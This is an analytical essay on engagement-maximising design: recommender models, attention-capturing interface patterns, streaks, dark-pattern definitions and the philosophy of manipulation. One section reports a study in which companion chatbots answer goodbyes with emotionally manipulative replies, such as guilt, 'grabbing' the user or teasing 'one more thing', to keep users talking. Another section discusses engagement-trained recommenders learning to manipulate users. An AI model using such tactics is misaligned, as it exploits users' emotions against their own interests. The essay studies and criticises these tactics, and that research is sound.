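
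### Correcting the signal

Platforms can also learn from surveys, and Milli and colleagues cite a consensus among industry experts that doing so can improve retention. But survey answers are scarce and hard to predict.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a use for surveys that needs far fewer answers than predicting how each person would rate each post. A platform could ask a sample of people how they felt after a session and compare their answers with how long they had stayed. In the feed with p at 0.9, q at 0.8 and v at 3, a session of ten items leaves the user better off by about 3.7 on average, but one of thirty leaves her worse off by 5.7. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the platform can infer that its content is valuable but hard to stop watching.

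Measuring use over a longer period can also help, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back. Suppose W is 1 for the first user and 2 for a second user, who has better things to do. With p at 0 and the other values as before, each watches five items. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the first user watches nine items and the second stays away. The average session has grown from five items to nine, but total viewing has fallen from ten to nine, a sign that something is wrong. The platform sees this sign only if people foresee a bad session and stay away, not if they open the app out of habit.

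User controls, such as a "show less" button, let people correct a feed directly. But few people use them, and those who do often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want. Using the controls also takes effort, which some people may have little of to spare. In *r/ADHD* (2026), an analysis of posts to an online forum, members said that tools for supporting self-control could require the same effort they were meant to save, and that they blamed themselves when the tools stopped working.

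What people say they want is also biased. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over answers, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and partisanship in the feed, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. The tweets shown were less hostile to the reader's own side, but about as hostile to the other side as before. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and a platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

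Both models assume that a platform should serve the reflective self, whose wishes they treat as the user's real interests. This is a value judgement that data could not establish. Someone who plans to watch documentaries but always ends up enjoying comedies may lack self-control, or may be wrong about what she likes. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement. This respects people's decisions, although it leaves the choice to the reflective self.

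### The sense of "inherent" this supports

The argument from inconsistent preferences comes closest to showing that engagement maximisation is technically unavoidable, but it applies fully only to a platform whose sole data is how long people stay. Such a platform cannot reliably tell a feed that serves users from one that traps them, whatever its motives. The argument is weaker for a platform that also has ratings, surveys or records of who comes back.

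Removing advertising might not solve the problem, since a public broadcaster that judged its app by hours watched could make the same mistake. Advertising still matters, because a company that earns money from the extra hours has less reason to check whether it is making that mistake.

In the model, unwanted viewing can come from autoplay as well as from the ranking. Autoplay raises p without changing any of the videos, because it makes the reflective self less likely to regain control. The effect depends heavily on what is playing. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.14 unwanted items per session, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five.

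## Interface features that prolong use

An interface can prolong use by changing what happens when a person does nothing, what she loses by leaving, or how often she gets reminders about the app. A company can build such features without knowing what she likes, although many work better when combined with a recommender.

In *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces*, Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis (2023) reviewed 43 papers and sorted interface features that prolong use into eleven "attention capture damaging patterns". They selected the papers from 1,334 records in a computing database, dated 2000 to mid-2022. They define these patterns as ones that designers use to exploit psychological vulnerabilities, and that often lead users to lose track of their goals and the time, then regret it.

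| Pattern | What the user meets | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | More content loads before the page ends | 16 |
| Neverending autoplay | Another video starts by itself | 14 |
| Disguised ads and recommendations | Adverts and suggested posts that look like friends' posts | 14 |
| Guilty pleasure recommendations | Personal suggestions that appeal to her weaknesses | 12 |
| Fake social notifications | Alerts that imitate or exaggerate other people's activity | 9 |
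| Recapture notifications | Alerts meant to bring her back after she has left | 7 |
| Grinding | The same task many times over to earn a reward | 7 |
| Casino pull-to-refresh | A swipe that may or may not bring something new | 6 |
| Attentional roach motel | Easy to join, hard to log out or close the account | 6 |
| Playing by appointment | A loss if she doesn't return on time | 5 |
| Time fog | Little sign of how long she has been there | 1 |

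The last column shows how often researchers have discussed a pattern, not how strongly it affects people. The review also included only papers on manipulative design that linked particular features to overuse, so it was very unlikely to find that the features are harmless.

### Autoplay and infinite scroll

When a YouTube video ends, autoplay starts another after a countdown of a few seconds. Viewers have to decide to stop and tap the screen, whereas without autoplay the viewing would end unless they chose another video. Facebook and Instagram also start videos as soon as they scroll into view, so users can begin watching without having chosen to.

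Autoplay is thought to prolong viewing through inertia. The end of a video is a natural moment to choose between stopping and continuing, and autoplay lets people continue without choosing. Most of the evidence is self-reported. Monge Roffarello and colleagues cite a study in which YouTube users often said that autoplay and recommendations made them feel less in control. One described "just one more" turning into a couple of hours. In another study, people rated autoplay as one of the more influential designs they were shown, but also as more acceptable than designs that hide information. These reports show that people notice autoplay's influence, but not how many minutes it adds. YouTube's autoplay is easier to turn off than most because the switch is in the video player.

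Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where readers of older websites had to click for more. Snapchat has hidden a similar boundary. When a user swipes past the last story from a friend, an influencer's story appears, with no sign that the friends' stories have run out.

Researchers usually say that infinite scroll prolongs use because it takes little effort and offers *variable rewards*. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that rewards on an unpredictable schedule are especially good at keeping a behaviour going. If every post has a 20% chance of being worth reading, a reader never reaches a point where she knows the next one will be dull. If the good post were always the fifth, she would know after reading it that the next four were dull, and could leave then.

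Skinner's finding is well established, but its application to feeds is largely an analogy. One paper in the review says only that the effects can be "understood or at least reasoned about" using established theories. Interviews give some support to a different explanation, that scrolling can reduce self-awareness as an absorbing film does. Twitter users in one study described a "zombie"-like state.

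If variable rewards are the main reason people keep scrolling, the interface is only partly responsible. An alphabetical list of a user's contacts would scroll just as smoothly but contain no surprises. In a feed, the surprises come from the posts, which a recommender chooses on most large platforms.

### Pull-to-refresh and notifications

Pull-to-refresh lets users check for new posts by dragging the screen downwards. A small wheel spins and new posts may or may not appear, so someone who has seen everything can always try again. Critics compare the gesture to pulling a slot machine's lever, and the proposed mechanism is again variable reward.

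Monge Roffarello and colleagues expected to find complaints about pull-to-refresh in email too, since people also check their inboxes compulsively, but five of the six papers on the gesture concerned social networks on phones. They suggest that it is most troublesome when users can't predict whether anything will appear or how good it will be. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on which services researchers chose to study. Nobody in that literature seems to have separated the effect of the gesture from that of the posts.

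Recall notifications try to bring people back after they have stopped using a platform. Instagram has invited users to look at "today's most watched reels", and Amazon has sent the message "Save on something you'll love". Such alerts are typically on by default. LinkedIn users had to turn off each type of notification separately.

An alert interrupts people and reminds them of the app, often hinting at gossip or approval that they have to open the app to see. The evidence for interruption is better than for most of these features, because earlier research links notifications to distraction, lower productivity and stress. But that research covers notifications in general, including messages people would be sorry to miss. For alerts sent only to restart a session, the review relies more on users' accounts. One Facebook user, for example, doubted they would think about the site at all without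 something popping up every half hour.

### Hidden clocks and difficult exits

The evidence is thinnest for hidden clocks, or "time fog". The term comes from a single paper, which observed that Netflix's player did not show how much time had passed since a video began. Monge Roffarello and colleagues add mobile games that fill the screen and cover the phone's clock. It is plausible that people who can't see the time don't notice when they have stayed longer than they intended. The review cites a study by Tran and colleagues of "the 30-minute ick factor", the bad feeling people get when they realise they have spent a long time on social media without noticing. But most phones display the time above a social media feed, so a visible clock may not help much.

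Obstacles to logging out or closing an account are easier to verify, because anyone can count the steps. In 2010 Facebook moved its logout button from the top bar into a menu. One study found that to close a Facebook account, users had to find the right settings page, choose between deactivation and deletion, enter a password, give a reason and dismiss a final suggestion to log out instead. Logging in again within 30 days cancelled the deletion.

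Each step in logging out or closing an account gives the user another chance to give up, and a small or badly placed button is easy to miss. It is less clear how much this adds to use. Difficult exits probably do more to keep accounts open than to lengthen a session, because a person can close an app with one swipe however hard it is to log out.

### Recommendations on the list of patterns

"Guilty pleasure recommendations" are personalised suggestions that a person enjoys to some extent but feels guilty about afterwards. Unlike a button or a countdown, this pattern is damaging because of the video chosen, since the same box could contain a suggestion the person is glad of.

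Monge Roffarello and colleagues accept that recommendations can improve a service. In the YouTube study they cite, participants described recommendations as reducing their control in 77% of cases and supporting it in 23%, depending partly on whether they had come for something specific or just to pass the time. They attribute the harm to a mismatch between the platform's goals and the user's, which is a criticism of the ranking objective. Their list of attention-capturing interface designs, the best known of its kind, therefore mixes interface features with recommender systems, and it is evidence against interface features alone only if the entry on recommendations is left out.

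The review classes four of the patterns as deceptive: disguised ads and recommendations, fake social notifications, difficult exits and hidden clocks. It classes the other seven, including autoplay and infinite scroll, as seductive. There is a separate dispute over whether seduction is enough to make something a dark pattern.

### What a teenager encounters

In *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) counted these features on 17 services, including shops and app stores as well as social media. The European Commission had designated each service as very large, meaning that it had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

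In spring and summer 2024, the researchers, mostly from the University of Washington, created an account on each service for a fictional 17-year-old girl in Europe. They explored the service with its default settings, then followed other accounts and exchanged messages with a second fictional teenager. They stayed away for a week to see what the service would send, then returned and deleted the accounts. They recorded everything on video, and two of them coded the recordings. In their first trial, the coders disagreed too often. After they rewrote the definitions, their agreement reached 0.715 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

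They found 583 instances, with at least one in every service. An earlier version of the paper (2024) splits the total into 334 in apps and 249 on websites. TikTok's app had 36 and Apple's App Store had nine. Social media apps averaged 27.5, compared with 14.8 for shopping apps and 13 for the two information apps.

Chen and colleagues grouped the designs by strategy. In the apps, the shares were:

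- **pressure** (34%): creating a sense of obligation, for example with a badge to clear or a streak to maintain
- **lull** (28%): making it effortless to continue, as autoplay and infinite scroll do
- **entice** (20%): offering rewards, teasers or tempting content
- **trap** (18%): making it hard to leave, as with the five steps needed to log out of TikTok, which the researchers had to look up with a search engine

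Pressure was more common than the autoplay and endless feeds that dominate public debate. In one example from LinkedIn, clicking a red badge led to a prompt to congratulate a contact, then to a chat window with the message already written. One tap sent the message and triggered an alert for the contact. LinkedIn could do all this without predicting what either person would enjoy.

These figures count the kinds of feature a teenager may encounter, and are weak evidence of their effects. One autoplay setting could add more time than ten badges. The researchers included designs whatever the designer intended, and they counted personalised "guilty-pleasure" content under enticement, so the total includes more than interface features. They had no adult account for comparison, so the study can't show whether platforms treat teenagers differently.

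### Streaks and games

A streak is a simple feature that counts consecutive days of activity. Snapchat shows how many days in a row two people have sent each other pictures or videos, and one missed day ends the streak. Duolingo, a language-learning app, has streaks for daily lessons. In FarmVille, a farming game that became popular on Facebook, crops lost their value if the player didn't come back in time to harvest them.

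With a streak, a user loses something by staying away from an app for a day, and the loss seems to grow with time. After 200 days, a user who doesn't spend two minutes in the app loses a count that took most of a year to build. On Snapchat, missing a day also ends a friend's streak, which adds social obligation. This explanation makes sense, but the pattern comes from an analysis of game design, and only five papers in the review support it.

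Streaks mainly increase return visits. One short lesson is enough to keep a streak going on a language app, so streaks might add little to the time people spend there but would do more to raise the number of daily users. They can also help people do what they intended, such as practising Spanish every day, though some may end up repeating the easiest lesson just to keep the streak.

Games can also lengthen play without a recommender system by requiring repetition. In *World of Warcraft*, players kill monster after monster to gain experience points. A game that charges by the month benefits if players take longer to finish.

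### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, have no feed to scroll through, but a conversation with one can end with a goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A company can therefore detect when a user is about to leave.

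The researchers then tested six companion apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Across all 1,200 farewells, the share was 31%.

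De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to what each company wants from its app. Flourish fits this explanation, but it is only one app. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads but had very different rates. The test also didn't record why the chatbots replied as they did. Some of the apps host user-created characters, so a clingy reply may reflect how a user wrote the character.

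To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies at random, after which people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
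|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report increases of "up to 14×", but that figure applies only to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose by at most 82 seconds, or about sixfold.

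The hint kept people talking by making them curious. The more forceful replies made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt had no detectable effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to become attached to a chatbot. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many people were being polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

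In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It made people more curious but did not change how much they enjoyed the chat.

The participants were paid volunteers who had not chosen the app and said goodbye when instructed to, so the figures may not apply to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. The evidence is still stronger than for most of the features above, because the researchers randomly varied one message and measured what people did.

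The last column of the table is relevant to the argument that companies will avoid tactics that drive customers away. That argument applies to the chatbot that grabs the user's arm, but not to the hint, which kept people longest without making them more likely to say they would quit.

### Problematic use and the word "addiction"

Two major reports assessed the wider evidence in November 2026. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's in-house research service, covers the business model, the features and the psychological mechanisms. Although its title calls such design addictive, the report describes problematic use that "might result" from it and potential risks to well-being. It also identifies gaps in knowledge and points of debate.

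The other report came from an international expert commission convened by the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to *Problematic internet use* (2026), a summary from a university whose researchers took part, the commission estimates that problematic use may affect more than 10% of the world's population. Problematic use covers compulsive shopping, gaming, searching for health information and some sexual behaviour online, as well as social media. The estimate is rough because researchers define and measure problematic use differently.

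The commission names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as features that can reinforce excessive use, and it considers the evidence sufficient to justify regulation. It acknowledges that problematic use could be a cause or a result of the anxiety, depression or poor sleep linked to it.

José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, criticised the report in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un problema* (2026), which collects experts' reactions for journalists. He pointed out that the report is a position statement, not an empirical study. In his view, the commission lacked sceptical members and selected evidence that supported its conclusions. He compared "problematic use of the internet" to problematic use of the urban environment, since people do many different things in both. He worries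 that a general internet category will make gambling disorder, which can occur online or offline, seem less serious.

Perales also objected that the commission assumes an addiction model and claims wide agreement on it without good grounds, although he allows that the model may fit gambling. His point about categories has some support from within the commission. Zsolt Demetrovics, one of its members, and his colleagues advise caution with the term "smartphone addiction" because the problem lies in particular applications and not in the device (Demetrovics, Czakó et al., 2026).

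Supporters of the addiction model also have newer evidence. *Why We Can't Stop* (Fischer, 2026) reports that a team led by Matthias Brand at the University of Duisburg-Essen has tested and confirmed his I-PACE model of how people lose control over gaming, social media and similar activities. The model describes how personal traits, emotions, thoughts and self-control interact. The finding helps explain why some people can't stop, but it doesn't establish how much autoplay or streaks contribute to the difficulty.

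A feature can prolong use without causing addiction. For example, the people who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had been using the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Heavy use is not always a problem either. The commission distinguishes intensive but healthy use from use that damages someone's work, relationships or daily life.

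## Whether engagement-prolonging features and ranked feeds are dark patterns

Almost anyone who uses the term would call a fake notification a dark pattern. Autoplay, infinite scroll and engagement-ranked feeds are harder to classify, because the term originally meant tricks that got people to give up money or personal information, and researchers have never agreed on one definition.

### From shopping tricks to time spent

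Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010. He described them as tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to, "like buying or signing up for something". Gray, Kou and colleagues reprinted eleven types from his list in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, and none of the eleven descriptions mentions time spent. "Sneak into basket" adds an item the shopper never chose, "hidden costs" reveals a fee at the last step, and "forced continuity" starts charging when a free trial ends. "Privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's chief executive, gets people to share more than they intended.

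In 2018 Gray and colleagues collected 118 examples of dark patterns, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and news sites. They sorted the examples into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Most of the examples they describe concern payments, sign-ups or personal data, but a few concern how long people use a product. When Uber drivers tried to stop for the day, the app urged them to continue until they reached an arbitrary target. The mobile game Candy Crush Saga pushed players to buy extras, and those who refused had to play longer to get the same result.

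For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) wrote software that acted like a customer on about 11,000 shopping sites, opening product pages, filling a basket and going to the checkout. The software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11%. The true number is probably higher, because the software covered only the text on product, basket and checkout pages.

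The most common types were:

- messages that stock was low (632 instances)
- countdown timers on offers (393)
- messages about other shoppers' activity (313)
- "confirmshaming", which makes people feel bad about refusing (169)

The researchers also checked the timers every four hours for five days. They found that 157 of the 393 were false, because the timer restarted or the offer was still available after it ran out.

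Many of these patterns hurry people. Low-stock warnings, countdowns and vaguer "ends soon" messages made up 61% of the instances, and a shopper who thinks a sale ends in ten minutes will probably decide and leave sooner. Autoplay and infinite scroll instead lengthen visits. The crawl is good evidence that dark patterns are common in online shops, but not about designs that keep people watching.

According to *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of the research, a 2013 paper on video games named two dark patterns that involve players' time, grinding and playing by appointment. A 2014 book on apps added "temporal" patterns, which demand too much time or leave people feeling they have wasted it. Both gaming patterns later appeared on Monge Roffarello and colleagues' list of designs that capture attention.

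Some recent definitions are much wider than Brignull's. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) includes "other software solutions" as well as interfaces, and covers anything that "covertly or overtly" makes people do what they otherwise would not. Taken literally, this includes good recommendations, which are hard to regard as dark. In the MovieLens experiment, for example, people were more than twice as likely to watch a film if the site had recommended it, so some of them did something they would not otherwise have done.

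### Five tests

The 2021 review compared 19 definitions of dark patterns from academic papers, legislation and official reports. None of the four kinds of element it looked for (features of the interface, the way it affects users, the designer's role, and benefits or harms) appeared in every definition. Eight definitions required the designer to act intentionally, four required a benefit to the service, and four required harm to users. The review concluded that the field is united by a set of related concerns, and compared this with the legal scholar Daniel Solove's account of privacy.

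Five tests recur in these definitions and in the philosophical work on manipulation:

- deception: whether the design gives people a false belief
- hidden influence: whether it affects them in a way they don't notice
- pressure: whether it uses guilt, urgency or repeated requests, or makes one choice harder than another
- working against the user's interest: whether the company gains at the user's expense
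- undermining autonomy: whether it stops people from making decisions they would recognise as their own

Deception is the easiest criterion to check, but several well-established dark patterns do not involve it. For example, one confirmshaming button for refusing a discount read "No thanks, I like paying full price", which is irritating but misleads nobody. Gray and colleagues define dark patterns as "deceptive functionality", yet the 2021 review points out that nagging, one of their own categories, is not inherently deceptive. Autoplay could therefore still be a dark pattern even though it operates openly.

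A feature can be "hidden" because people can't see that the site is trying to influence them, or because they don't notice its effect on them. Mathur and colleagues use the first sense when they say that confirmshaming is not covert, since people can see the attempt. They use the second when they class countdown timers as partly covert, since some shoppers don't realise that the timer, though in plain view, makes them feel rushed. Autoplay is not hidden in the first sense but may be in the second.

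The test of interest depends on which interests count. Greene and Shmueli (2020) observe in *Beyond Our Behavior* that the usual definition of a dark pattern does not distinguish "organismic" interests, roughly what people react to, from "reflective" ones, roughly what they would choose after thinking about it. Someone who watches another episode at midnight may satisfy an organismic interest but act against a reflective one. The two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model are divided in the same way. Unless we decide which self matters, we cannot use the test to classify most engagement-prolonging features.

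Mathur and colleagues note that most features that encourage impulse buying are not dark patterns. A shop that shows several photographs of a coat, or lets people return it, will probably sell more coats, but it does so without subverting anyone's decision. By the same reasoning, a feature is not a dark pattern just because it increases viewing.

### The tests applied to four cases

The table applies the tests to a typical version of each design. The fake notification reports a message that nobody sent. Autoplay is on by default, with a visible countdown and an off switch. The scrolling feed has no end. The ranked feed orders posts mainly by predicted likes, replies and viewing time, and does not show users how much weight each one gets.

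| Test | Fake notification | Default autoplay | Infinite scroll | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes | No | No | Not usually |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Visible, but people may not notice its effect | Visible, but people may not notice its effect | People may know it is ranked, but not why a post came first |
| Pressure | Yes, if it suggests that someone is waiting | Slight, since there are only seconds to cancel | No | Not from the ranking itself |
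| Against the user's interest | Almost always | Depends on the video and the viewer | Depends on the posts and the reader | Depends on how well engagement matches what she wants |
| Undermining autonomy | Yes | Possibly, if she meant to stop | Possibly, if she loses track of what she came for | Possibly, if it keeps drawing her away from her own plans |

Only the fake notification clearly meets all five tests. Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020) say in *Dark Patterns*, for example, that the dating service Match.com knowingly let scammers generate fake messages. A false alert can both deceive people and bring them back to an app, so some engagement-seeking designs are also dark patterns.

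Default autoplay resembles what Gray and colleagues call preselection, in which a company selects its preferred option for users in advance. They count this as a dark pattern partly because the default is often against users' interests. But enrolling employees in a pension by default also relies on inertia, as autoplay does, and it leads more people to save. Relying on inertia therefore does not by itself make a default a dark pattern, so the case against autoplay has to rest on what it leads people to do.

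Infinite scroll does not meet one of the tests that Mathur and colleagues use, which is whether a design places unequal burdens on the choices it offers. They count only explicit choices in the interface. Autoplay with a cancel button meets the test because it offers such a choice and stopping takes more effort than continuing. Infinite scroll offers no such choice, and prolongs reading by removing the point at which the reader would have had to decide whether to continue. The test was developed for checkout pages, so it was unlikely to cover such designs.

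Hidden influence is one of the main tests for a dark pattern, and the ranked feed does worse on it than autoplay. A viewer can see the countdown and switch autoplay off, but she can't see that a post came first because the software predicted she would argue with it. This is a problem for the view that engagement maximisation belongs with dark patterns and not with recommenders.

Still, undisclosed ranking methods are common and often harmless. Newspaper readers don't know how the editor chose the front page, and shoppers don't know why the shopkeeper put a particular lamp in the window, but any arrangement has to put something first. The charge of hidden influence is much stronger if the platform misleads people about how it ranks items, for example by presenting a paid placement as the best match for a search. It is also stronger if the platform picks out people who seem anxious and shows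 them something to buy.

### The argument from definitions

The second step of the claim, that engagement maximisation fits dark patterns better than recommenders, can be defended from the meanings of the two terms. On many accounts, a dark pattern serves the operator against the user. *Towards an Understanding of Dark Pattern Privacy Harms*, a 2021 workshop paper, describes outcomes that "benefit the platform over the user", and Gray and colleagues say that such designs replace user value with shareholder value. On these accounts, a design that put users first would not be a dark pattern. A recommender is software that selects and orders items, and it would still be one if a charity ran it for its users' benefit. Pursuing engagement whether or not users gain from it therefore seems closer to the idea of a dark pattern.

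This is correct, but it may follow from the definitions alone. "Dark pattern" is a term of condemnation, while "recommender system" describes what some software does. Just as defining forgery as dishonest does not show how many signatures are fake, these two definitions do not show how often real recommenders work against their users.

A fairer comparison would describe both autoplay and recommenders in neutral terms. Autoplay is software that starts the next video, and a recommender is software that chooses it. Either can help someone who wants music while cooking, or keep someone watching who is trying to go to bed. If critics compare harmful versions of both, or harmless versions of both, the definitions give no reason to blame the interface more than the ranking.

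The argument also conflates working against the user, which is part of many definitions of a dark pattern, with raising engagement, which is not. Narayanan and colleagues cite Facebook, which asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts and then used the numbers to target advertisements. This served the company against users' interests without requiring them to spend more time on the site.

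Autoplay deceives nobody. If a dark pattern has to deceive, autoplay is not one, which weakens the case for classing engagement maximisation with dark patterns. If working against the user is enough, autoplay can qualify, but so can a feed that learns to show people things they regret watching. A definition that includes autoplay but excludes such feeds would need some other test.

One argument against counting ranked feeds as dark patterns is that most definitions cover only interfaces, and the order of posts is not part of the interface in the ordinary sense. But this limit defines a field of study and doesn't show that influencing users through an interface is worse than influencing them through ranking. The 2025 definition has dropped this limit, and *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* counts personalised recommenders as dark patterns.

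The other test concerns how the influence works. With autoplay, the next video plays unless the viewer acts to stop it, whereas ranking changes how good or tempting the next item is and leaves stopping as easy as it was. This difference gives some support to treating the two separately, although in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a more tempting video and an autoplay timer have the same effect.

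The argument over what counts as a dark pattern is more useful for choosing remedies than for classifying features. People lose nothing if a platform removes its fake notifications. If a video site removed its ranking, users would face an unsorted pool of videos, so it makes more sense to change what the ranking optimises for. Autoplay falls in between because some people want it, and a platform can leave it off by default and let them turn it on.

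### Manipulation without a manipulator

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions as questions of manipulation. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes them as defining it as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document that described working out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertisement timed for such a moment would fit their account well, but default autoplay fits it poorly, at least if a visible countdown means the influence is not covert.

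Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. They cite cases, described in the 2021 review, in which someone openly offers an incentive that the other person can't resist. On this view, a platform could still be manipulative even if it shows a countdown before autoplay or explains how its feed works. These philosophers then have to say how strong a temptation must be to count as manipulation, because a bakery that displays cakes in its window also tempts people openly.

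Intention is more problematic. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. The platform's software has learned that people like her often click on advertisements for ticket sellers after seeing such photographs, so it shows her one, and she buys tickets to see a band she only vaguely likes. In a second version, there is no advertisement, but her friend Brandon happens to message her at that moment to suggest the concert. The effect on Alice could be the same, but Brandon has not manipulated her, because he did not know how she was feeling.

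Standard accounts explain the difference by what the manipulator intends or how he regards the other person. Graff argues that this makes them a poor fit for platforms, because it is unclear who has the intention:

- The company might, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and its public statements are too carefully controlled to reveal them.
- Individual employees might, but a company can produce a result that none of them foresaw.
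- The algorithm might, but the idea that software has intentions is itself highly controversial.

The objection is weaker for some of the four cases than for others. Somebody writes the text of a fake notification, somebody decides that autoplay will be on by default, and engineers deliberately choose the weights in a ranking formula. A company that gives replies a high weight means to get more replies, even if nobody there meant to make Alice feel inadequate. But the company lacks an intention about how the software will influence her, which the standard accounts require.

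Carroll and colleagues offer incentives as a partial substitute. Software has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. They suggest that a recommender trained on engagement might steer people into a long video series because those who have watched six episodes may feel they should finish. No engineer would have to plan this. But software may not act on an incentive, because it may lack the data or the ability to find the strategy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people.

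Their analysis also complicates the popular remedy of asking platforms to aim at the long term, which is safe only if the long-term goal is something other than engagement. A recommender trained to get the next click has little opportunity to change the person clicking, but one that plans over many sessions could increase engagement by gradually making her more dependent or more predictable. Training a recommender to maximise visits over the next year could therefore reward it more for changing people than training it to maximise today's clicks.

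Some philosophers have tried to drop the requirement that manipulation be intended. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt describe manipulation through engagement maximisation as emerging from the whole arrangement, without any one person intending it. In another chapter, Pepp and colleagues propose that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to affect people as it does helps explain why it happened. This condition separates Graff's two versions. Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, but the platform chose that sequence because similar sequences had led similar people to click.

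An autoplay setting that a company kept because a trial showed longer viewing would also meet this condition, as would a clearer product photograph that a shop kept because it raised sales. Pepp and colleagues present the condition as necessary but not sufficient for manipulation, so a further test is needed to distinguish the two cases.

Graff thinks their proposal moves in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex model produced a particular feed. He prefers to leave open whether the word "manipulation" applies. He argues that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained. He compares this to negligence. A housing company is at fault if its building collapses on the tenants, whatever it intended, and exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if nobody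 can show who became ill because of it.

In this account, autonomy requires that people be able to act for good reasons and that their decisions fit their wider commitments. Suppose Alice has decided to learn French in her free evenings. One night out makes little difference, but if her feed regularly draws her into plans unrelated to anything she cares about, she has less say in how her life goes, even if she enjoys each evening.

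This approach suits autoplay and infinite scroll as well as ranking, because it doesn't depend on deception, secrecy or motive. Applying it requires knowing how large the risk is, since Graff holds that influence is a problem when it is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. He describes his examples as mostly illustrative, so he sets a standard but doesn't show which platforms fall short of it.

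In another chapter of the same volume, Anne Barnhill warns against spending too long on whether an influence is manipulation. She suggests asking what worries people when they use the word. People object to a fake notification because it is a lie. They may object to autoplay because it takes away a moment to decide, and to a ranked feed because the software learns their weaknesses and doesn't show why each item was chosen. These complaints can all be justified even if no single term covers them.

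### What people want to want

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes the strongest claim against recommenders themselves, that they frustrate some of their users' desires "by design". Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Brown holds that people are true to themselves, in one sense, when they act on desires they endorse. The 2023 abstract *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* had already used the distinction to separate what engages people from what they "truly want to want".

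According to Brown, recommenders can't follow second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour. Suppose someone skips one video and then spends twelve seconds on another. She may have enjoyed it and want more. It may only have caught her eye, in which case she may have no preference between the two, prefer videos like the one she skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. She may have hated it and watched anyway, or not watched at all because her husband was talking to her. The platform records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to show her more videos like it.

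Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept using the limits into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do. It does not show whether ranking, autoplay or something else causes the extra use.

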